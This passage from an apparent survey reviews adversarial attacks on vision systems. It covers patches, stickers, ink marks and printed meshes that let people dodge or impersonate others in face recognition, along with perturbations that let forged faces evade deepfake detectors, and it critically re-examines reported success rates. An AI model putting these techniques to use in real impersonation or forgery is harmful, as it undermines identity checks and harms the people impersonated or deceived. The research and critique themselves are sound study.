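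An impersonation attack must make the model rank one particular person first, and its success depends heavily on who that person is. Hwang and colleagues hid their patches in a pair of glasses and tried to make each of ten people pass as each of the other nine. The attack succeeded in 46.8% of the digital attempts on average, but in 84% when the target was the easiest person to impersonate and in only 13% when it was the hardest. Dodging succeeded 58.0% of the time on average over 22 people, but six of them were misidentified in every photograph and two in none. An average from a small group can depend heavily on who takes part.

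### Ink marks in near-infrared images

Xie and colleagues optimised the outlines and positions of their ink marks, but not the colour, to attack systems that compare a near-infrared picture with a gallery of ordinary photographs. They used three datasets, CASIA NIR-VIS 2.0 (725 people), BUAA-VisNir (150) and Oulu-CASIA (80). The four target models were ResNeSt, LightCNN and two versions of LightCNN, DVG and Rob. All four identified every test picture correctly before the attack, so the attack's success rates don't need correcting for existing errors.

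The score-based search placed four small marks on each face. Dodging succeeded if the correct person no longer ranked first, and impersonation succeeded if the target ranked first. Neither criterion used a similarity threshold.

Xie and colleagues compared the ink with printed adversarial glasses, a white-box attack that Cohen and Sharif published in 2023. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the four models. For the transfer attack, each average also covers the three possible substitute models for each target.

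| Dataset | Goal | Ink, score-based | Glasses, transfer | Glasses, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA NIR-VIS 2.0 | Dodging | 83.6 | 38.6 | 88.6 |
| BUAA-VisNir | Dodging | 70.6 | 30.7 | 94.5 |
| Oulu-CASIA | Dodging | 83.3 | 43.5 | 89.2 |
| All three | Dodging | 79.1 | 37.6 | 90.7 |
| CASIA NIR-VIS 2.0 | Impersonation | 53.0 | 5.4 | 23.4 |
| BUAA-VisNir | Impersonation | 38.9 | 22.3 | 93.0 |
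| Oulu-CASIA | Impersonation | 63.5 | 30.1 | 86.0 |
| All three | Impersonation | 51.8 | 19.3 | 67.5 |

The paper's text understates the ink's advantage in dodging. It compares a 65.45% success rate for the ink, which is the mean over dodging and impersonation, with 37.61% for the glasses, which covers dodging alone. In the table, the ink's dodging rate is 79.1%, so its lead is about 41.5 percentage points, not 27.8.

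But this lead does not show that an optimised outline works better than an optimised texture, because the two attackers had different information. The ink attacker could query the target thousands of times for each face. In the transfer test, the attacker with the glasses computed the pattern on a different model and got no feedback from the target.

The glasses did much better when the substitute closely resembled the target. DVG is based on LightCNN, and glasses computed on one of these two models and tested on the other achieved 88.5% for dodging, averaged over the three datasets, compared with 89.9% for the ink on the same models. For impersonation, the glasses achieved 62.4% without querying the target, compared with 51.9% for the ink. With full access to the target, the glasses also beat the ink on average for both goals.

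Impersonation on the CASIA dataset is a strange exception. The ink succeeded more than twice as often as the white-box glasses, although its attacker had less information and could not choose the colour, possibly because the two attacks had different targets. Xie and colleagues do not say how they chose the people to impersonate. Wei, Guo and Yu, for example, always chose the person whom the model already ranked second, who is the easiest possible target.

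### Shape and position tested separately

Very little evidence isolates the effect of shape on face recognition. Of the face studies discussed here, only Xie and colleagues' tests the outline separately, in one small dodging experiment on the Oulu-CASIA dataset. In the shape-only version, they chose the positions at random and optimised the outlines there. In the position-only version, they ran the complete attack, kept its positions and replaced the optimised outlines with plain shapes such as circles, squares, rectangles and triangles. The success rates are in per cent.

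| Model | Shape and position | Shape only | Position only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeSt | 72.00 | 4.00 | 18.39 |
| LightCNN | 92.31 | 17.95 | 14.36 |
| DVG | 89.74 | 23.08 | 12.05 |
| Rob | 78.95 | 23.68 | 34.87 |
| Mean | 83.25 | 17.18 | 19.92 |

The combined attack's lead is too large to be due to chance, even in this small experiment. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 75 to 78 pictures, or about one for each person in the dataset. At that size, a rate near 18% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points on each model, so the small difference between the two partial attacks could be due to chance.

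The position-only result understates what an attacker could achieve by choosing positions, because the search had found those positions for other shapes. A spot beside the nose that suits a long, narrow mark may not suit a circle, and Xie and colleagues did not search again after changing the shapes. A proper test would fix the shapes as four circles and let the algorithm optimise their eight coordinates with the same number of queries as the complete attack.

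The position-only rates also don't correspond to whole numbers of pictures (14.36% of 78 is 11.2), so they are probably averages over the different plain shapes, whereas a real attacker could use whichever shape worked best.

The shape-only version did include a search, so it is closer to a fair test, but Xie and colleagues did not report a digital baseline for plain shapes at random positions. Optimising the outline would have added about 15 percentage points if such shapes had fooled the models on 2% of the pictures, but only about 2 points if they had fooled them on 15%.

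The experiment also did not control for patch area. Under the limits on the corners, the largest possible mark has a hundred times the area of the smallest, so the algorithm could improve the attack by enlarging the marks. Xie and colleagues do not report the areas of the optimised marks or of the plain shapes that replaced them. Some of the gap between 83.25% and 19.92% may therefore be due to size.

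The experiment shows that outlines and positions found together work far better than either part of the solution alone, but it cannot show how much each contributes.

### Searching for the best position

Wei, Guo and Yu used ordinary decorative stickers as patches. They kept the stickers' shape and colours fixed and optimised only where to paste them and how far to rotate them. The main experiments were score-based attacks on face classifiers, which return a probability for each of the 5,749 people in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard dataset. They attacked 1,000 LFW photographs that the models had recognised before the stickers were added.

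The search modifies differential evolution in two ways. First, because successful positions cluster, it also tests eight positions around each of the best candidates. Second, its objective changes during the attack. It starts by lowering the probability of the correct person, but once another person's probability is close to that, it tries to make that other person the top prediction.

The next table compares the dodging success rates (in per cent) of this search, ordinary differential evolution and an exhaustive search of the permitted positions at 30 angles. All three used the same sticker.

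| Search | FaceNet | SphereFace | CosFace | Average queries, by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary differential evolution | 29.03 | 21.88 | 31.83 | 768–1,262 |
| Modified search | 76.26 | 64.08 | 69.82 | 478–629 |
| Exhaustive search | 79.52 | 67.31 | 73.89 | 11,640–13,128 |

Choosing the position and angle of an ordinary sticker was enough to defeat recognition on most of the photographs. These rates are not directly comparable with the 19.92% in the near-infrared experiment, because the stickers were coloured, the photographs used visible light, and the models and patch sizes differed. But they show how much a real search for position can achieve, and they make the 19.92% seem an even less fair estimate.

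The table also shows that a weak search can underestimate how often an attack could succeed. On FaceNet, ordinary differential evolution succeeded on 29% of the photographs, although a successful position existed on nearly 80%. Xie and colleagues also used differential evolution for their shape-only test, where it had more queries but had to optimise 32 distances instead of a position and an angle. It may have missed outlines that would have worked, so 17.18% is a lower limit on the success rate that shape alone can achieve at random positions.

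The dodging rate on SphereFace also depended on the sticker, ranging from 42.74% to 64.08% across the three tested. Wei, Guo and Yu observed that stickers with colourful patterns or facial features tended to work better, which suggests that texture affects the attack even though nobody had optimised the colours.

The way a system assigns a name to a face can change the result even more. When Wei, Guo and Yu replaced FaceNet's classifier with a comparison of vectors, the dodging rate for the sticker in the table fell from 76.26% to 43.68% on LFW, but only from 81.78% to 75.41% on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. A success rate against a face classifier therefore may not hold for a system that compares vectors, even if both use the same underlying network.

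Like the near-infrared study, this study compared its score-based attack with attacks that had no feedback from the target. Adversarial hats and glasses reached 28.85% and 21.21% on FaceNet as transfer attacks. The stickers' lead of almost 50 points again reflects both the patch and the attacker's access.

### Stickers with learned outlines

In *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World*, Shen, Yu and colleagues (2020) optimised both the outline and the texture of stickers in an attack called FaceAdv. They changed the outline because they wanted to cut off the corners, which can cover part of the eyes when a square sticker is on the bridge of the nose.

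For each of three stickers, a neural network generates a square texture and a mask that cuts it to shape. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish these masks from a collection of circles, squares, pentagons, hexagons and heptagons. The first network must produce masks that resemble these shapes while making the target model fail. It trains on the target's gradients, so the attack is white-box.

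The resulting outlines are much simpler than those of a deformable patch on a classifier. When Shen and colleagues gave too much weight to fooling the target, the shapes became uncontrollable and hard to cut out. They also saw no point in adding five-pointed stars to the collection, because cutting a star from a square discards much of the texture. FaceAdv favours compact shapes because the square is fixed and every dent makes the sticker smaller, whereas DAPatch can use the area freed by a dent elsewhere.

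In digital tests, FaceAdv's success rate for dodging was 84% on ArcFace, another common recognition model, and 100% on both CosFace and FaceNet. For impersonation, it reached 63.17%, 88.67% and 94.50% on the three models, compared with 14.83%, 70.83% and 25.67% for an eyeglass attack. This time both attackers had full access to the target model. The stickers and glasses covered different parts of the face, so the outline is only one possible reason for the difference.

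The experiments on sticker settings varied the stickers' location and size but not their outline. Shen and colleagues tested all ten ways of placing three stickers in five candidate regions, and the most effective combination was different for each model. FaceNet was most vulnerable to stickers above both eyes and on the bridge of the nose, while the most effective combinations against ArcFace and CosFace included the fold between the nose and mouth.

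Sticker size had a large effect on the impersonation rate. Increasing the side of each square from 80 to 100 pixels raised the rate from 16.89% to 56.67% on ArcFace and from 58.00% to 89.33% on CosFace. The researchers measured these sizes on a 600×600-pixel template of the face's surface, before cutting the stickers to shape. The larger squares have only 56% more area, so even a modest difference in size could hide the effect of a face sticker's shape or be mistaken for it.

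Research in this field has focused more on the position and pattern of patches than on their shape. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes stickers as flexible because the attacker can optimise both their position and their pattern. An earlier review, *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022), describes a face study that found the two equally important.

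### Better textures inside a fixed outline

In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models* (2021), Xiao, Gao and colleagues kept the outline fixed and obtained large gains by changing how they searched for the texture. They wanted patches that would work on models other than the substitute model used to create them. Optimising each pixel directly was unreliable. As they allowed larger changes, success on other models first rose and then fell, because the patch increasingly relied on peculiarities of the substitute model. The pixel-based attack worked best when each pixel could change by no more than 40 brightness levels, a stricter limit than in an ordinary patch attack.

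Xiao and colleagues generated the patch with StyleGAN2, an image generator that turns a list of numbers into a picture of a face. The attacker optimises those numbers instead of the pixels, so the patch can contain only patterns that the generator can produce, such as eyes and eyebrows. The researchers expected different recognition models to respond to facial features in similar ways, which would help the patch transfer.

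The next table gives impersonation rates in per cent on LFW for patches computed on ArcFace and tested on two other models. An attack succeeded if the similarity exceeded the threshold at which the model was most accurate on ordinary pairs of faces. All the patches had the same eyeglass-frame outline.

| Content of the frame | CosFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| Same region of the target's face, without optimisation | 31.00 | 18.25 |
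| Optimised pixels, starting from the attacker's face | 31.25 | 20.25 |
| Optimised pixels, starting from the target's face | 42.25 | 23.50 |
| Generator trained on cars | 6.25 | 8.00 |
| Generator trained on faces | 50.00 | 40.00 |

In the first row, which serves as a control, just pasting part of the target's face into the frame produced a match with CosFace in 31% of attempts, and ordinary pixel optimisation hardly improved on that. The face generator raised the rate by 19 points on CosFace and almost 22 on FaceNet. The version trained on cars fooled ArcFace, its substitute model, in 98.25% of attempts but rarely transferred to other models, which supports the idea that facial features caused the gain.

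Changing the texture while keeping the outline constant raised the success rate on CosFace from 6.25% to 50.00%. In the classifier experiments of Chen and colleagues, the largest gain from deforming a textured patch was 11.3 points. Those experiments were white-box attacks on object classifiers, so comparing the two results does not measure the relative importance of shape and texture, but the CosFace result shows how much an attacker can gain without changing the outline.

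*SAP-DIFF* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach with a diffusion model, a newer kind of generator that produces an image by gradually removing noise. The patch is a face mask. The attack converts the attacker's and target's faces into the diffusion model's internal representation and blends them as a starting point. It then adjusts the blend to suppress the attacker's features, move towards the target's features and increase the recognition model's similarity score.

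On 500 pairs of people from each of two datasets, SAP-DIFF achieved impersonation rates of 93.2% to 98.0% on ArcFace, CosFace and FaceNet, with an average of 11 to 54 queries. Removing the term that guides the texture towards the target's features reduced the rate on LFW from 98.0% to 54.6% on ArcFace, from 93.2% to 62.6% on CosFace and from 95.0% to 70.6% on FaceNet. The patch was a mask in every test, so these differences come from the texture alone.

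The comparison with earlier attacks is less convincing. Wang, Yao and colleagues report an average improvement of 45.66 points, but their figures for the 2021 generator attack are identical to the best results in the original paper. One of them, 65.75%, would mean 328.75 successes out of 500 pairs, but it fits the 400 pairs used in 2021. Several figures for the stickers of Wei, Guo and Yu also match their original paper exactly. The 2021 patches were eyeglass frames, which cover much less of the face than a mask, and the attacker had no feedback from the target. The improvement therefore reflects larger patches and better access to the target as well as a better texture.

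It is also unclear how much access to the target model SAP-DIFF needs. Wang, Yao and colleagues describe it as a black-box attack that uses only the vectors the target returns. But their algorithm takes the gradient of a loss that includes the target model, and computing that gradient exactly requires the model's weights. An attacker could estimate the gradient from queries, but the algorithm doesn't include that step, and 11 to 54 queries would be very few for an estimate.

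The success rates above 93% apply only to models used to compute the patches. Patches that Wang, Yao and colleagues computed on FaceNet alone succeeded in only 3.5%, 0% and 6% of attempts on three commercial services. Using FaceNet, ArcFace and CosFace together raised these rates to 75.5%, 5.5% and 19.5%. The researchers suggest that the first service may use a model similar to one of these three.

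## Physical trials

When researchers paste a patch into an image file, the model receives the exact pixels that the attack computed. With a real patch, printing, lighting and camera position change the colours or outline that the model receives.

### How the camera changes an outline

When a flat patch turns by an angle θ around its vertical axis, its apparent height stays the same and its apparent width is multiplied by cos θ, provided the camera is far enough away to ignore perspective. This leaves 97% of the width at 15°, 87% at 30° and 50% at 60°. The rays of a deformable patch also appear to change direction, so a ray drawn at 45° appears at 49° when the patch is turned by 30°. A circle then looks slightly elliptical, but a spiky outline becomes a different spiky outline, which the attack may never have tested.

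On skin, the distortion differs from one part of the face to another. Suppose the head is roughly a cylinder, with one mark 30° to the left of its centre line and another 30° to the right. From the front, both marks appear at 87% of their full width. If the head turns by 30°, one mark faces the camera squarely and the other appears at half its width. The alignment step in a face recognition system can straighten a tilted head but not one turned to the side.

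A patch covers only 44% as many pixels at 6 metres from the camera as it does at 4 metres, and thin spikes may blur into the background. Lighting changes the contrast along the patch's edge, and a single-coloured patch has no other pattern. Printing mainly affects the texture, because printers cannot reproduce every colour.

### Printed patches beside everyday objects

Chen and colleagues tested printed patches on objects from ten ImageNet classes, including envelopes, pens and rulers. They photographed each class in five placements, for a total of 50 scenes. In the examples they show, they computed a patch from a photograph of the scene, printed it, placed it beside the object and photographed the scene again under the same light. The patches covered about 5% of the image, and an extra term in the loss favoured smooth textures. The table gives the percentage of photographs that the classifier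 mislabelled.

| Patch | View | Lighting | Mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16 |
| DAPatch | Head-on | Low | 56 |
| DAPatch | Head-on | Medium | 60 |
| DAPatch | Head-on | High | 60 |
| DAPatch | −30° | Medium | 40 |
| DAPatch | +30° | Medium | 44 |
| PS-GAN | Head-on | Medium | 44 |
| GAP | Head-on | Medium | 34 |
| Plain white deformable patch | Not stated | Not stated | 30 |

These rates are far below those for image files, where DAPatch fooled four ImageNet classifiers on at least 95.9% of the photographs with a patch area of only 3%. The physical rates also include eight scenes that the classifier got wrong without a patch. If those scenes stayed wrong, DAPatch changed the label in 22 of the other 42, or 52%. The figures for PS-GAN, GAP and the white patch are 33%, 21% and 17%.

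The trial used only 50 photographs per attack, so some of the differences could be due to chance. If the photographs are treated as independent samples, the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. If two attacks were equally effective, a gap as large as the 16 points between DAPatch and PS-GAN would arise about 11% of the time, and one as large as the 26 points between DAPatch and GAP less than 1% of the time. The white patch's 14-point lead over no patch would arise by chance about 10% of the time, so the trial is weaker evidence that the outline works by itself than Chen and colleagues suggest.

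The photographs were not really independent, however. Attacks on five pictures of the same kind of object may succeed or fail together, which would make the true uncertainty larger. But the researchers probably tried all the attacks on the same scenes, so a scene-by-scene comparison could be more precise. The published totals give DAPatch eight more successes than PS-GAN but do not show how the two compared in each scene. The lead would be convincing if DAPatch succeeded wherever PS-GAN did, but it could easily be luck if DAPatch alone succeeded in 14 scenes and PS-GAN alone in six.

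Chen and colleagues attribute the lower success at ±30° to the change in the patch's shape. Its smaller apparent size is unlikely to be the main cause, since a 13% loss of width only reduces its area from 5% to about 4.3%. But turning the patch distorts its texture as well as its outline. The main text gives no results for GAP or PS-GAN at these angles, so it is unclear whether the success rate would have fallen less for patches with fixed outlines.

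### Ink marks on moving faces

Xie and colleagues computed their ink marks from a front-facing infrared picture, then filmed faces looking straight ahead, looking up and turning by up to 30°. Each 35-second video had about 350 frames. For comparison, they also filmed faces with ink marks in random places and faces wearing printed versions of the adversarial glasses from their digital experiments.

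The table shows the percentage of frames in which each attack succeeded. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the search for outlines and positions ignored how skin reflects infrared light.

| Model | Optimised marks | Glasses | Random marks | Optimised without reflection model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeSt | 95.4 | 100.0 | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| LightCNN | 83.5 | 55.4 | 28.9 | 18.5 |
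| DVG | 80.1 | 22.5 | 13.9 | 26.4 |
| Rob | 70.8 | 78.7 | 50.3 | 49.5 |
| Mean | 82.5 | 64.2 | 46.0 | 44.7 |

The optimised marks had the highest mean, but the glasses did better on two of the four models. The marks' lead comes from LightCNN and the closely related DVG, so it may reflect one family of networks. Xie and colleagues do not say whether they computed each pair of glasses with access to the model under attack. In their digital tests, such access changed the dodging results by more than 50 points.

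They also conclude that only optimised shapes and positions can exploit the models' weaknesses. The ResNeSt result contradicts this, since random marks succeeded in 90.9% of the frames and optimisation added only 4.5 points. On LightCNN and DVG, optimisation added 54.6 and 66.2 points, which is strong evidence that it helped against those models. These gains combine the effects of shape and position, because neither was optimised in the random marks.

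Some of the 90.9% on ResNeSt may be due to the volunteer's movement rather than the ink. All four models identified every picture in the digital tests, but they might not recognise a volunteer who was looking up or to the side. A video of the same face without ink would have been a valuable control.

Consecutive frames are a tenth of a second apart and almost identical, so the 350 frames make the results look more precise than they are. If the frames were independent, a success rate of 80% would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If only one frame per second added new information, the video would amount to 35 observations, and the standard error would be about 7 points. Both figures apply to only one face in one session. Xie and colleagues do not state how many volunteers took part, although success varied widely between people in the digital glasses attack of Hwang and colleagues.

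The physical results for impersonation are also incomplete. When the attack aimed at a chosen person, ResNeSt's probability for the volunteer's true identity fell from 1.00 to 0.26, and the other models' probabilities fell too. Xie and colleagues do not report how often the models accepted the volunteer as the target.

### Modelling the light on the skin

In an image file, a mark can be completely black. On skin, its brightness depends on the direction of the light and of the camera. Xie and colleagues estimated it from the original pixel:

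x_adv = I · f(l, v) · x_orig.

Here I is the intensity of the infrared light, and f describes how much of the light arriving from direction l the surface reflects towards the camera in direction v. They used a standard formula from optics:

f(l, v) = D_d + D·F·G / (4 cos θ_l cos θ_v).

The first term, D_d, is diffuse reflection, which looks equally bright from all directions. The fraction describes shine by modelling the surface as a collection of tiny mirrors. D is the distribution of their tilts, F is how strongly they reflect at a given angle, and G accounts for the light that neighbouring mirrors block. θ_l and θ_v are the angles that the directions to the light and the camera make with a line perpendicular to the surface.

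In the test without the reflection model, the search assumed that all pixels in the marks were black. The mean success rate was 44.7%, slightly below that of random ink, and the optimised marks did worse than the random ones on three of the four target models. With the reflection model, the mean rose by 37.6 points. The gain was largest on LightCNN, at 65 points, and smallest on ResNeSt, at about 10. Without the reflection model, success fell by more than 90% when the volunteer looked up or to the right.

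An outline optimised for the wrong brightness may therefore bring no benefit. This is plausible because the search fits the outline to the contrast between the mark and the skin, which is much stronger for a black mark than for a grey one. However, the two versions required separate marks and videos, so small differences in placement or movement may account for some of the gap.

### One outline for two cameras

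In the standard test of their cross-modal patch, Wei and colleagues filmed a person standing indoors, facing an ordinary camera and a thermal camera 4 metres away. Each 20-second video had about 200 frames. A frame counted as a success only if both detectors gave the person a confidence below 0.7, a lenient threshold.

The patch succeeded in 73.5% of the frames. The rate was 71.0% at 6 metres, so the loss of pixels had little effect. It fell to 61.5% when the person sat down and to 57.0% outdoors. Turning the person caused the largest drop, as the next table shows. The table also includes a test on a car, which Wei and colleagues added in the journal version.

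| Angle | Person | Car |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 73.5 | 93.5 |
| ±15° | 67.0 | 86.5 and 85.0 |
| ±30° | 46.5 | 81.5 and 80.5 |

On the car, the success rate fell by about 12 percentage points between 0° and 30°, compared with 27 on the person. The geometry would predict this difference, because a car is rigid and has fairly flat panels, while clothing folds and curves around the body. The success rate also fell less with distance than one might expect, from 96.5% at 1 metre to 83.5% at 5 metres. But the trials used only one car and one person, and the frames of each video are again closely related.

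Wei and colleagues simulated how the outline would look from the left and right so that it would work from several directions. They located 33 points on the body in pictures taken from different angles and used these points to calculate a homography, a formula that maps a flat surface in one view to its appearance in another. The search then scored each outline by its worst result across three views and two cameras.

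This raised the physical success rate by about 30 points on average. Most of the improvement must have come from the turned views, since the rate from the front could rise by at most 26.5 points. The patches also moved from the middle of the body towards its sides. Wei and colleagues suggest that a patch in the middle becomes a narrow strip when the person turns. With a patch on each side, one can still face the camera.

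The physical trial does not measure how much the outline contributed, because none of the videos shows a plain circle or square. Wei and colleagues made this comparison in the digital tests, where they replaced the optimised outlines with simple shapes and kept the patches' positions and sizes. The success rate fell from 73.33% to 15.00% for circles, 5.83% for triangles, 2.50% for squares and 0% or 3.33% for rectangles, depending on orientation.

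This is better evidence for the effect of shape than the similar test on infrared face recognition, because the search adjusted only the outlines and their positions gave them no advantage. However, as in the white-patch test on image classifiers, the attack did not adjust the simple shapes to each picture.

The outlines are less effective when placed inaccurately. In a simulation, moving the patches by 3 pixels reduced the success rate from 73.33% to 64.17%, and moving them by 5 pixels reduced it to 55.00%. For scale, the search started from circles with a radius of 15 pixels. Removing 10% of the patch lowered the rate to 60.83%. For 5% removal, the reported rate is 68.83%, but the stated drop of 5 points and the test set of 120 images both imply 68.33%.

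### Simulated faces in controlled poses

Attacks are hard to compare fairly on volunteers, who cannot repeat a pose exactly. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition*, therefore built 3D models of 200 faces from photographs. They rendered each face with adversarial glasses in 30 up-and-down positions, 30 left-and-right positions, 20 lighting conditions and 108 combinations of all three. That makes 188 images per face, or 37,600 in total. The head turned by no more than 15° in any direction.

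The next table shows white-box impersonation rates on CosFace, in per cent, for the faces from CelebA-HQ, a set of high-quality celebrity portraits. The first attack optimised its patch over random two-dimensional changes to the picture, such as rotations and shifts. The second used the face generator of Xiao and colleagues, and the third combined this generator with the simulated poses and lighting.

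| Attack | Up and down | Left and right | Lighting | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat changes | 60.1 | 85.2 | 94.8 | 31.8 |
| Face generator | 68.1 | 95.1 | 98.1 | 48.6 |
| Face generator with 3D changes | 83.7 | 95.4 | 98.9 | 67.3 |

The first attack succeeded on CosFace in 99% of cases under small rotations and projective distortions of the picture. Moving the head in three dimensions and changing the light reduced its success to less than a third, although no turn exceeded 15°, so testing only these two-dimensional changes would have been misleading. Nodding reduced the attacks' success more than turning sideways did, so a trial that varies only the left-right angle may overestimate how well a patch on the face works.

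Changes in pose and lighting made dodging easier but impersonation harder. One simple attack, computed on CosFace and tested on ArcFace, made the model miss the right person in 27.4% of images when the face turned sideways and in 68.3% when pose and lighting changed together. Between the same two conditions, the attack's impersonation rate fell from 12.6% to 5.2%. This is probably because a change of pose or light makes two pictures of one person less similar even without a patch, which helps someone avoid recognition but not match a particular face. The near-infrared trial's main results appear to measure dodging, so this also strengthens the case for filming an unmarked face in that trial.

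Yang, Dong and colleagues checked the simulator with five volunteers, each of whom tried to pass as one person from LFW. The glasses optimised over 3D changes succeeded in 64.6% of the tests with up-and-down movement, compared with 42.4% for the glasses from the face generator alone. The rates were 69.4% and 53.5% with sideways movement, and 72.4% and 57.7% with changes of lighting.

The simulator reproduced the ranking seen in the physical trials but not the rates, although the paper concludes that it approximates physical performance well. In both settings the 3D method did better, and up-and-down movement caused the most trouble. But the simulated rates on LFW faces were higher than the volunteers' results by 27 to 41 points for the face generator and by roughly 20 to 29 for the 3D method. The simulator does not model a printer's colour errors, which may account for part of the gap.

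The simulation also understated the difference between the two methods. With sideways movement, both succeeded on more than 94% of the simulated images and were about 3 percentage points apart, but the gap was 16 points on the volunteers. A simulator is therefore useful for finding which poses cause problems, but estimating actual success rates requires real faces. All of these glasses had fixed outlines, and similar tests of glasses with an optimised outline would show whether pose reduces their success more than it does for fixed outlines.

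### Printed face meshes

Most physical trials on face recognition have been small. In *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023), Yang, Liu and colleagues counted between 3 and 30 physical tests in each of seven earlier studies. Their own trial used 50 pairs of attackers and victims, though not necessarily 50 people, since one volunteer can attack several victims.

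A transfer attack on commercial products used a 3D-printed mesh in place of the flat patch. Optimisation changed both the relief and the colours of the mesh, but its outline was fixed to one of three regions: around the eyes, around the eyes and nose, or over the lower face.

The first test measured the similarity scores that three recognition services gave the attacker and victim. The mean scores rose from 22.2 to 82.5, from 8.5 to 84.2 and from 24.1 to 74.9 per cent, but these averages do not show how many attackers scored above the services' thresholds. Four commercial services that check for masks and other disguises accepted the meshes in 41 to 48 of the 50 cases.

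Complete devices, which combined recognition with such checks, were harder to fool. One accepted 23 of the 50 attackers, but with a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 33% to 60%. Three others accepted 6, 7 and 3 of 10 attackers, too few attempts to rank them.

It is less clear how much of the success came from the optimisation, because the search started from the victim's own facial features and the mesh resembled the victim from the beginning. In a digital test, starting from random noise instead reduced the success rate on one recognition service from 84.75% to 45.25%. The natural control would have been a mesh that copied the victim's features without optimisation, but the main paper does not report one.

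The digital experiments did test the relief and the colours separately. For meshes around the eyes and nose, computed on ArcFace, changing only the relief fooled the same service in 84.25% of attempts, compared with 77.50% for changing only the colours and 87.00% for changing both. Three-dimensional shape can therefore matter as much as texture on a face. However, relief is a different property from the outline of a flat patch, and the researchers did not optimise the outline. The main paper also gives no physical results by pose, so it does not show whether the printed relief kept working when the wearer's head turned.

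## Experiments on face forgery detectors

A forged face usually stays digital, so an attacker who wants it to pass as real doesn't need to print or photograph it. Faint changes to every pixel, which rarely survive printing, can therefore reach a forgery detector almost intact. This is probably the main reason researchers have mostly attacked these detectors with whole-image perturbations. However, social networks generally compress uploaded videos, and compression can distort the perturbations, as a camera would in a physical attack.

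Several studies measure a detector's performance by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more likely to be fake than a randomly chosen real picture. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. An AUC near 0 means that the detector rates almost every fake as less likely to be fake than the real pictures. Ma and colleagues describe AUC as a summary over all possible thresholds, so it does not show how many fakes the detector would miss at a particular threshold.

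### White-box attacks and compression

Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, attacked a ResNet-50 that detects wholly synthetic images, including faces. The detector was trained on images from one generator but also recognised images from ten others, and its AUC was 0.97. Apart from one visible patch, the changes to the pixels were tiny. When the attack changed 1% of the pixels by one brightness level out of 255, half of the fakes passed as real. Changing fewer than 11% of the pixels was enough for nearly all of them to pass.

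Fooling an ImageNet classifier requires perturbations roughly ten times larger than fooling the detector does. When Carlini and Farid averaged the perturbations over 2,000 images, they found a regular pattern aligned with the 8×8 blocks that JPEG compression uses. They suspected, but had not confirmed, that the training images contained a JPEG artefact. If a detector relies on such a faint signal, a very small change to the image can remove or imitate it.

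*Adversarial Deepfakes* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2020) tested whether small pixel changes that fool a forgery detector still work after compression. The experiments used FaceForensics++, a standard dataset of 1,000 real videos and 4,000 fakes from four forgery methods. With white-box access to the detector XceptionNet, the attack made it label 99.85% of the fake frames as real. The largest change to any pixel averaged about one brightness level. Saving the videos as JPEG-compressed frames reduced the success rate to 58.46%, with a range of 43% to 95% across the forgery methods.

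Hussain and colleagues then optimised the perturbation over random blurs, noise, shifts and resizing, much as Brown and colleagues had optimised their patch over random positions. The success rate after compression rose to 98.23%, but the largest pixel change also grew from about one level to three. Much of the improvement came from these larger changes, since when both versions changed pixels by at most about two levels, the rates were 84.96% with the random transformations and 74.69% without them.

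A score-based version of the attack fooled XceptionNet on 94.73% of the uncompressed frames and 63.69% of the compressed ones. It needed an average of 985 queries per frame, or almost 300,000 for a ten-second clip at 30 frames per second. The attack was less effective against a detector that examines seven frames at a time. After compression, that detector labelled 24.43% of the fake sequences as real, compared with about 8% before the attack. A white-box attacker could still fool it every time, even after compression, by optimising over the random transformations.

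### Transfer between detectors

For a transfer attack, Carlini and Farid trained a smaller substitute network, a ResNet-18, on images from the same generator as the target's training images. The substitute was a weaker detector than the target, with an AUC of 0.85 compared with 0.96, but perturbations computed on it lowered the target's AUC to 0.22 without changing any pixel by more than one level.

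Gandhi and Jain (2020) had similar success attacking two networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, in *Adversarial Perturbations Fool Deepfake Detectors*. Before the attack, the networks detected 99.7% and 95.4% of the fakes. When the perturbations were computed on the other network, each detected at most 27%. But both networks were trained on the same 10,000-image dataset, whose fakes all came from a single generator, and a real attacker may not know which fakes the target was trained on.

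*Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection* (2020) tested universal perturbations, single patterns that an attacker can add to any frame. The most transferable pattern fooled every unseen detector at least 75% of the time. A pattern computed using another detector succeeded 20% to 100% of the time, depending on the model tested. The patterns could change each pixel by up to about 40 brightness levels, and they were easier to see than perturbations computed for each frame.

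### Changing frequencies

Some detectors look for abnormal fine patterns in the image's frequencies. In 2022, Jia, Ma and colleagues, in *Exploring Frequency Adversarial Attacks for Face Forgery Detection*, altered the frequencies directly. They applied the discrete cosine transform to each block of pixels to get a weight for each coarse or fine pattern. Their hybrid attack alternates between adjusting these weights and adjusting the pixels.

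The transform is reversible, so changing the weights also changes the pixels, and both kinds of step could in principle lead to the same image. But a pixel step changes every pixel by the same amount, while a frequency step can change a whole pattern at once and makes larger changes to patterns that carry more of the image's energy.

The table shows the hybrid attack's success rates (%) on FaceForensics++. Jia and colleagues counted only fakes that the detector had caught before the attack. The attack is white-box when the two networks are the same.

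| Computed on | Tested on EfficientNet-b4 | Tested on ResNet-50 | Tested on XceptionNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-b4 | 83.2 | 22.7 | 1.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 41.4 | 65.4 | 49.6 |
| XceptionNet | 1.5 | 8.5 | 70.5 |

An ordinary pixel attack computed on ResNet-50 fooled EfficientNet-b4 on 3.9% of the fakes and XceptionNet on 2.3%, so the frequency steps greatly improved transfer from ResNet-50. They made almost no difference to transfer between EfficientNet-b4 and XceptionNet.

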